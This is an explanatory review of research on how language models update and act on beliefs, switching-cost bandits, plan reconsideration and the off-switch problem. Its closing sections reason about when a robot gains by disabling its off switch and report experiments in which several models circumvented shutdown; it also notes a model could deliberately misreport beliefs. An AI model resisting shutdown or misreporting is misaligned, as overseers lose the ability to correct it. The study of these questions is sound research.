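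They first tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose parameters are publicly available. They asked each model for its beliefs and also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a fact, such as the opponent's type, from the network's internal activity. In early rounds, the beliefs decoded by the probe followed Bayes' rule much better than the stated beliefs. But by round 10, the correlation between changes in the decoded beliefs and the changes Bayes' rule required had fallen to less than half its initial value. It fell that far by the third turn in a poker game and in a word game where players try to identify an impostor. For Llama, the slope of the decoded changes against the required changes began near 1 and later dropped below it, so the model's beliefs still moved in the right direction, but not far enough.

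The stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same decline. The decline was slower for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering.

Late under-reaction doesn't always affect the choice. If the model is already 98 per cent sure of the second type, another A should raise that probability to 99.1 per cent. A model that moves only half as far in log-odds would reach 98.7 per cent, and the difference would rarely change the best action. The error matters more when a model forms the wrong belief early and then needs too many contrary moves to abandon it.

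### How the two results fit together

Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-reacted to evidence in the laboratory tasks, but in the games its updates shrank relative to Bayes' rule as play went on. The choice of models therefore can't fully explain the conflicting results.

In the game, the prompt gives the probability of each move for each type of opponent. In the laboratory searches, the model has to judge for itself how much it can infer from one result about hundreds or thousands of untested combinations, and it also chooses which evidence to collect next.

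The measures can also give opposite results for the same agent. Suppose a player remembers only the opponent's latest move and shifts its belief half as far from even odds as Bayes' rule requires. It assigns the second type a probability of 0.6 after every A and about 0.42 after every B. The slope is 0.5, which indicates under-reaction. But its belief keeps moving between 0.42 and 0.6 without approaching certainty, so it over-reacts by Augenblick and Rabin's measure.

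The games provide some evidence of uneven memory. After fifteen rounds, probes could recover the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's internal activity more easily than the moves in between. This makes the explanation plausible, but applying it to the laboratory study would require a similar test there.

Some of the over-reaction in the laboratory may be a response to the list of experiments in the prompt rather than to their results. In an earlier experiment by Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), which Akke and colleagues discuss, open-source models performed no worse when they received randomly shuffled outcomes. Akke and colleagues suggest that models stay close to the candidates listed in the prompt, which shuffling doesn't change. Their own models did pick candidates unusually similar to those already tested. If a model's beliefs moved just as much after shuffled results,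 that would show it was reacting to the list.

### Whether the choice follows the belief

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the link between belief and choice without assuming what a model values. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout information about patients in four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or declined to decide.

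If a model's stated probability of heart disease includes everything relevant that it has inferred about a patient, its diagnosis should give no further information about whether the patient has the disease. Suppose a model states a probability of 30 per cent for each of 100 patients, then diagnoses heart disease in 50 of them and rules it out in the other 50. If 20 of the first 50 have the disease and only 10 of the others do, the model's diagnoses reflect information that its stated probabilities left out.

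The models failed this test in all sixteen combinations of model and task, counting GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning as two models. The size of the failures was measured by how much the error in predicting the true diagnosis fell when the model's choice was used alongside its stated probability, rather than the probability alone.

They also tested whether a model's choices shift steadily towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill as the stated probability of illness rises. They didn't assume what each action is worth, so a model passed if at least one set of values would make the shift steady.

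| Model | Average fall in error when the choice is added | Tasks with a clear, steady shift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average fall in error could be zero, given its uncertainty. Only Llama 4 Scout clearly violated the steady-shift requirement, and it did so in the fever task. The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore seem to capture usefully, but incompletely, what guides their choices. Noise in these statements could explain part of the gap. If a model states 25 per cent for a patient on one occasion and 35 per cent on another, its choice may reflect a steadier belief than either number.

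Sobotka and colleagues found a larger gap in their games. The prompt stated the payoffs, so they could calculate the best action. In one game, playing A earns the model 3.7 points if the opponent plays A and 9.1 if the opponent plays B, while playing B earns 8.5 and 4.2, respectively. A model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to the opponent playing A should choose B, which earns 7.21 points on average, compared with 5.32 for A.

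Always choosing the best action for the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. This percentage overstates the gap because it counts small improvements the same as large ones. In the example, always choosing B would beat choosing it with probability 0.95 by less than a tenth of a point. It is more informative to measure how far a model gets from random play towards the best possible play. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34 per cent of that distance, and acting on its decoded belief would have covered almost all the rest.

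GPT-5.4 mini came much closer to acting on its stated beliefs. Choosing the best action for those beliefs would have improved its expected payoff in 8.5 per cent of games with two actions, but in 28.1 per cent of games with three. The experiments described here include no models released after March 2026, so it is unclear whether later models still have this problem in larger games.

A model can also choose well without an accurate belief about the variable the researchers probe. In the version where the opponent's type was hardest to decode, Llama 3.1 70B chose the best action 94 per cent of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves and the payoffs, without first inferring the opponent's type.

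In the laboratory tasks, the beliefs that GPT-5-mini read from a model's reasoning had a correlation of 0.76 with those inferred from its choices. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the reasoning often mentioned the experiments that the model was about to choose. But GPT-5-mini did not simply copy those choices, since in 35 per cent of rounds the model left out an option that GPT-5-mini had rated most probable. These omissions don't necessarily conflict with the model's beliefs, because a sensible experimenter sometimes tests an uncertain option to learn about it.

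The models proposed exploring in 92 per cent of their reasoning, and 94 per cent of those proposals named at least one option that the models then tried. But when their reasoning expressed a stronger intention to explore, it did not lead them to candidates that were less like those they had already tested.

### Choices that change without evidence

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes opinions that change because of new evidence from opinions that drift because a model keeps nudging the user. Its benchmark contains 2,400 histories, each with 10 to 50 conversations between a user and a model. In some conversations the user learns something new, and in others the model could influence the user without offering evidence. Human annotators, who have a record of any new information, score the user's opinions from −1 to 1 after each conversation.

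One of the benchmark's measures shows how well a model keeps up with a change that evidence caused:

score = 1 − (error in the model's estimate / size of the user's change)

If a user's opinion of a treatment rises from −0.5 to 0.3 and the model estimates 0.1, the model scores 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If it still estimates −0.5, it scores zero. Myakala and colleagues tested seven models, including Llama 3, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models that adapted most to the user were poor at resisting drift, while those that kept more closely to the facts missed real changes of opinion.

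These scores concern the user's opinions, so a model could do well even if its own choices were unstable. But researchers could use the same distinction to study choices. They could present the same decision after new evidence, after a user expresses an opinion without evidence, and after an irrelevant conversation, and compare how often the model switches its choice in each case.

To tell whether evidence changed a model's choice, researchers would also need to know how often the model switches when asked the same question again. A model that picks one action with probability 0.55 and another with probability 0.45 will give different answers on two independent tries about half the time, because 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. Yamin and colleagues made a similar comparison for stated probabilities. They told the models that answers would be scored by squared error, which rewards honest reporting.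 This changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as repeating the original question did, but it changed those of Llama 4 Scout considerably more.

An action's name can affect a model's choice. Llama 3.1 70B often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was named A, but a much lower probability when it was named B. The model still favored A when the actions were listed in a different order. GPT-5.4 mini tended to favor B, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were mostly free of the bias. Renaming two actions can therefore reverse a strongly biased model's choice without changing its beliefs or the payoffs.

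A model's choice can also change when its own belief is stated in its prompt. Sobotka and colleagues added the beliefs decoded from each of the three open models to that model's prompt. This gave the models no new evidence about the opponent, but their choices changed substantially. Their payoffs did not consistently improve.

In the laboratory tasks, removing the list of past experiments from the prompt made models more willing to try uncertain candidates. The models could still learn from the results through a statistical tool, although the researchers also disabled some of its filters. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider uncertainty as well as performance did not change how much the models explored.

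### What choices reveal about the ranking behind them

A choice depends on values as well as beliefs, so different combinations of the two can lead to the same choice. Suppose a model states a 30 per cent probability that a patient has heart disease and diagnoses it. This is reasonable if missing a case is five times as bad as a false alarm, because diagnosing is then the better choice whenever the probability is above one in six. If the two errors are equally bad, the model should rule the disease out. When a new prompt changes the diagnosis, the model may have changed its estimate of the risk or the weight it gives to each error.

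Yamin and colleagues' tests can show that no coherent set of values fits a model's choices and stated beliefs. A model that passes behaves like some coherent agent with those beliefs, but it may not hold them itself. A sophisticated enough model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

Probing a model's internal activity only partly explains its choices, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the three open models used the decoded beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to push their apparent beliefs towards a different strategy for the opponent. In about 70 per cent of trials in the simple games, this moved the models' choices towards those they made when the opponent really used that strategy, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The decoded belief therefore has some influence on which action ranks first,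 but other parts of the computation also affect the ranking.

A model's answers in different conversations also may not come from a single set of beliefs. If they do, the probability it gives that a patient is ill should equal the weighted average of the probabilities it would give after learning some further fact, such as whether the patient exercises. Yamin and colleagues asked models for all the numbers in this calculation and found that they were typically much less consistent with each other than those from a statistical model trained on the real data. Models whose choices matched their stated beliefs well did not necessarily do better on this test.

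This kind of inconsistency can make a model reverse its choice predictably. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of having a disease at 20 per cent, but would put it at 35 per cent if it learned that the patient exercises and at 40 per cent if it learned that the patient doesn't. If its threshold for diagnosis is 30 per cent, it will rule out the disease now but diagnose it after either answer.

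## The costs of keeping a ranking fixed and of revising it

So far, an agent whose ranking reversed could usually switch to the new top action without losing anything. In practice, switching often means losing time, money or other people's trust. If that loss is c, the agent should switch only when the new action is better than the current one by more than c.

Suppose the rescuers at the mine have prepared to leave both shafts open, and changing plans would cause a delay that loses 0.3 lives on average. Switching to blocking A then saves 10p − 0.3 lives on average, which exceeds nine only when p is above 0.93. Without the delay, the threshold was 0.9. Once they have switched, the same delay means they should switch back only if p drops below 0.87. Between 0.87 and 0.93, they should keep whichever plan they already have. Two teams with the same evidence and values may therefore act differently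 because they started with different plans.

The cost also limits how often they change course. Without it, ever smaller movements of p around 0.9 could keep reversing the plan indefinitely, but the cost means that p must climb from 0.87 to 0.93 before each return to blocking A. By the same reasoning as for climbs from 0.5 to 0.9, rescuers who start at 0.5 and update correctly should expect to switch to blocking A at most 1.08 times, however long they listen.

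The switching cost c should exclude effort already spent on the old plan, because the agent can't recover it either way. If the agent will repeat the new action many times, it should compare c with the total gain over those repetitions. If more evidence will arrive soon, it may do better to wait even when the gain exceeds c, since it might otherwise incur a switching cost twice, once to switch and once to switch back.

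### How much switching a learner needs

Researchers who study repeated choice measure performance by regret:

regret = total loss, including switching costs − total loss of the best single action in hindsight

In *Bandits with Switching Costs*, Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) give the example of an investor who follows one of several financial advisers each day. If she sees only how her chosen adviser's tip turned out, she faces a bandit problem. If she also sees how the others' tips turned out, she has full feedback.

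In a stochastic bandit problem, each action's losses are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same. The agent can try one action many times in a row before trying the next, because when it collects the data doesn't matter. Dekel and colleagues point out that an agent that knows how much better the best of k actions is than the second best can identify the best action with at most k − 1 switches.

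If the agent doesn't know how far the best action leads the others, a few reviews of its ranking are still enough to keep regret low. After n tries of each action, its estimates are typically within about 1/√n of the true averages. An action that still looks competitive then can't be much worse than the best, so the agent can wait longer before its next review. With two actions and a million rounds, it could review them after roughly 1,000, 31,600, 178,000 and 422,000 tries of each, which requires only about five switches between actions. Each stage adds regret of the order of 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. The total is close to √T, the best order any strategy can guarantee over T rounds.

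In an adversarial problem, the losses can follow any pattern, including the worst one for the agent's strategy. Without switching costs, the best regret guarantee over T rounds is of order √T for a fixed number of actions. Dekel and colleagues prove that this rises to about T^(2/3) if every switch adds a loss equal to the largest possible loss in one round. Over a million rounds, this is an increase from the order of 1,000 to the order of 10,000. If the agent sees the loss of every action after each round, the best guarantee stays at order √T despite the switching cost.

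The proof uses a sequence in which the losses of all the actions rise and fall together, while one action is always slightly better than the rest. The learner is like an investor who stays with one adviser and can't tell whether a good month reflects the adviser or the market. To find out, she has to compare different advisers' results from about the same time, and each comparison requires a switch. With full feedback, she could compare the advisers every day without switching. In the stochastic problem, the market doesn't drift, so she can compare results from different months.

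A simple strategy comes close to the T^(2/3) limit by keeping the same action for each block of B rounds. It switches at most T/B times. The losses add regret of order √(TB), because the agent in effect makes fewer but larger decisions. With a million rounds and blocks of 100, switching and losses each contribute about 10,000. Shorter blocks would increase the switching costs, and longer ones would slow learning.

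*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) shows that blocks of this kind are not quite optimal. The losses just before and just after a switch give the fairest comparison, because the shared trend has the least time to move between neighbouring rounds. Gan's method switches up to four times in each block, at random moments, and gives most weight to observations near a switch. This improves the guarantee by a factor that grows with the logarithm of T to the power 2/3. For two actions and a million rounds, the factor is about 5.6, ignoring unknown constants, so learning with a switching cost is still much harder than learning without one.

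### Settled intentions

Reconsidering a plan takes time, even when the agent ends up keeping it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people with limited time to deliberate need intentions that resist reconsideration. Someone who has decided to drive to work on Tuesday can offer a colleague a lift, and the colleague can rely on her. If she reconsidered every hour, she would waste time and the colleague couldn't rely on her. On Bratman's view, a habit of leaving intentions alone can be rational because it works well over many cases, even if reconsidering would have been better in a particular case.

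In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton argues that it can be rational to refuse to reconsider a resolution when tempted. For example, someone who has resolved to stop smoking may go to a party where she would conclude that one cigarette was worth it if she thought about it again. If she refuses to think about it again, she doesn't form a new ranking, so she isn't acting against one, as a resolute agent would be.

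Both arguments need a limit, since an intention that could never be reconsidered would be as bad as one that was reconsidered constantly. Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it usually can't tell without reconsidering. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani treats this as a distinct problem in designing Bratman-style agents and looks for principles for when an agent ought to undo a commitment.

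*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared two extreme policies in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. "Bold" agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better than cautious ones when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time deliberating, but they did worse when it changed quickly, because they kept heading for holes that had disappeared.

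A rough calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose a plan becomes obsolete with a small probability λ at each step, following an obsolete plan loses g per step, and checking the plan costs r. An agent that checks every n steps pays r/n per step for checking. A change goes unnoticed for about n/2 steps on average, so the agent also loses about λgn/2 per step. The total is lowest when

n = √(2r/(λg)).

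If g and r are both 1 and λ is 0.02, the agent should check every ten steps. If the world changes a quarter as often, it should check every twenty. The agent needs a rough estimate of λ to use this formula, and an agent that seldom checks may be slow to notice that the world has started changing faster.

### Departing from a trusted policy

An agent that learns from records has another reason to keep its current policy, because an alternative's apparent advantage may be due to chance. Suppose a clinic's usual treatment is known to succeed 70 per cent of the time, and an alternative succeeded in 40 of 50 recorded cases. The alternative's observed success rate is 80 per cent, but the lower limit of its 95 per cent confidence interval is 69 per cent, so a cautious agent keeps the usual treatment. If the alternative had succeeded in 80 of 100 cases, the lower limit would be 72 per cent and the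 agent would switch.

Computer scientists have built this kind of caution into reinforcement learning. Conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford proposed in 2002, moves only part of the way from the old policy towards the new one. In 2019 Romain Laroche and colleagues proposed a method that copies the old policy wherever the data contain too few examples of an action. Rules like these can also prevent churn in an agent's behaviour if the agent keeps using the old policy until a new one passes the test.

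They guarantee that the agent will probably do no worse than before, which is useful if the old policy is good. If the old policy is bad, the rule can keep it in place. Suppose the clinic's alternative succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but doctors never use it because the rule hasn't approved it. The records never reach 100 cases, and the clinic keeps the worse treatment forever. If doctors try the alternative on one patient in a thousand, they need about 100,000 patients to collect 100 cases, and by then roughly 10,000 patients have had treatments fail when the alternative would have succeeded. A deliberate trial on 100 patients would have caused about ten extra failures even if the alternative had been ten percentage points worse.

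More data won't help if the records are misleading. In the kidney-stone records, which cover 350 patients per treatment, keyhole surgery has a misleading lead of 4.6 percentage points over open surgery. That lead is within the margin of error. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, it would be well outside the margin, and a cautious rule that ignored stone size would switch from open surgery to keyhole surgery, the worse treatment.

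### The off-switch game

Designers may want an agent to rank letting a human stop it above carrying on regardless, and to keep that ranking whatever it learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) models this choice with a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can take its intended action at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

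Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and the human judges it wrongly with probability e. If the robot defers, it gains 1 when the action is good and the human allows it, and loses 1 when the action is bad and the human allows it by mistake:

Deferring: p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Acting: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Acting overtakes deferring once p exceeds 1 − e. When the human is wrong one time in ten, the values are:

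| Probability that the action is good | Switching itself off | Deferring | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

If the human never errs, the robot always does at least as well by deferring to the human as by choosing any other option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to Good's theorem about free information, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is good. The robot would learn nothing about the action from a random shutdown, so it would not have this reason to risk one.

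When the human can err, the human's judgement is useful to the robot only if the robot is uncertain enough. "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. The paper also warns designers against making a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, because that would make it less useful.

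Deferring remains the better choice for longer when the stakes are high. If a bad action is worth −100 instead of −1 and the human still errs one time in ten, acting is better than deferring only when the odds that the action is good exceed 900 to 1, or p is above about 0.999. That threshold is still below certainty, so an agent that keeps learning could pass it.

### Why learning may end deference

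The best-known objection to relying on uncertainty is the problem of fully updated deference. According to *updated deference*, a reference page on LessWrong, a machine that defers because humans know more about its ideal goal would do even better to learn that goal by watching them and then pursue it alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a similar limitation of their own model, in which the machine learns about the objective only from the human's use of the off switch.

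The prospect of learning can lead a robot to resist shutdown while it is still quite uncertain. Suppose p is 0.8 and e is 0.1, so deferring is worth 0.7 and acting now is worth 0.6. If the robot could disable the switch, find out for certain whether the action is good and only then decide, it would expect 0.8. Although it can't predict whether its confidence in the action will rise or fall, it knows that it will no longer need the human's opinion.

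In this calculation the human loses nothing, because the robot's beliefs are correct and it bypasses her only when that serves her better on average. She can lose when the robot is overconfident. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that each action is good, but only 70 per cent are. It values acting at 0.98 and deferring at 0.89, so it acts, although acting is really worth 0.4 and deferring 0.6.

More evidence may not correct such an error. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this between two research groups, Eliezer Yudkowsky's MIRI and Stuart Russell's CHAI. It illustrates MIRI's side with a machine that is certain humans want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only which colour they prefer. The machine can learn the colour from people, but nothing it could learn would make it stop producing paperclips.

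A designer might try to prevent the machine from learning too much by making it believe that human behaviour reveals little about its goal. *updated deference* argues that this would also remove the machine's reason to defer, because deferring makes sense only if human behaviour is a good guide to the goal. It suggests that a solution may need a machine that expects its conclusions to be wrong however it updates. It compares this to the man's position in Death in Damascus, but offers no working proposal.

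Other work finds that deference can fail even before the machine has learned much. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an uncertain agent might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Agents with imprecise probabilities are a known example of the first problem, since they may pay to avoid free information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine can have different information. A rational machine always defers to a human who knows more than it does and never to one who knows less, but simple attempts to strengthen its incentive to defer can weaken it instead.

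### Replies

One reply is that a request to shut down is itself strong evidence that continuing could be catastrophic. Thorstad (2026) claims in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that arguments for shutdown resistance are often based on what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Likewise, an agent that receives an urgent request to shut down should give more weight to the possibility of catastrophe, and if it cares about respecting people's wishes, it has a further reason to comply.

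How well this reply works depends on the stakes. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure its action is good, and a human who errs one time in ten tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, its confidence falls to 68 per cent. If a good outcome is still worth +1 and a bad one −1, acting has an expected value of about 0.36 and the robot carries on. If a bad outcome is worth −100, the expected value is about −31 and it stops. The human's warning is therefore most effective when shutdown matters most, provided the agent understands what people would count as a catastrophe. Thorstad says that anyone who expects agents to ignore emphatic warnings must argue that they will be badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them. *updated deference* develops the first possibility, since an agent that misunderstands human values would interpret the warning through that misunderstanding.

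Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, keep the machine's uncertainty about human preferences but try to model it better. They prove that if the human sometimes errs, a machine will stay under her supervision only if it represents this uncertainty explicitly instead of relying on a single best guess. They also find that training could make people look less reliable than they are. Someone forced to choose between two answers she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that treats this as error will overestimate how error-prone she is and stop deferring too soon, so they recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable.

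Benavoli and colleagues make the shutdown instruction lexically prior to the task, so no gain on the task can compensate for disobeying it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly uses five separate measures of utility and ranks deference and keeping the off switch available above the reward for the task. Learning more about the task then can't make the agent rank acting above deferring, because the comparison no longer depends on p.

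The drawback is that the agent obeys even when it has good reason to think the human is mistaken. If its probability of 0.99 is correct and the human errs one time in ten, deferring gives up 0.09 per decision. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that an agent acting on an imperfect human's underlying preferences can do better than one following her literal orders. Lexical priority for obedience also needs careful limits when outcomes are uncertain, because an agent applying it strictly would sacrifice any amount of useful work to make itself even slightly more likely to obey.

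The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different way to make an agent's deference independent of its uncertainty. His proposed agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it has no reason to resist a shutdown that would shorten its run. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained programs to behave this way in small grid worlds. The programs chose between run lengths at random and collected coins efficiently within whatever length they had.

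Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much. Suppose it can collect one coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. If it chooses the length at random, it gets 50.5 coins on average, about half of what it could have had, yet it scores perfectly on a measure that compares each run only with others of the same length. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of someone who argues that he will be better off for not having paid his taxes whether or not he goes to prison. The argument fails because the choice affects the outcome, as with the businessman who could influence the election. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. A designer who fears that an agent will resist shutdown may still accept the loss, but Thorstad doubts that the evidence for such resistance justifies it.

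An agent can also learn to defer through training, without reasoning about uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from rewards when to ask a human and when to act alone, so it can ask only in risky situations. Since the habit comes from the rewards, it will be only as reliable as they are, and later training could change it.

Experiments show that such habits in language models can depend heavily on wording. Thorstad describes tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 circumvented the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind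 told three leading models exactly how to comply, the models stopped resisting. Since the original instructions asked the models to finish the problems and gave no reason for the shutdown, much of the resistance may have come from unclear priorities. None of the tasks involved serious harm, so the results are weak evidence about what a model would do if a human tried to stop it from causing a catastrophe.
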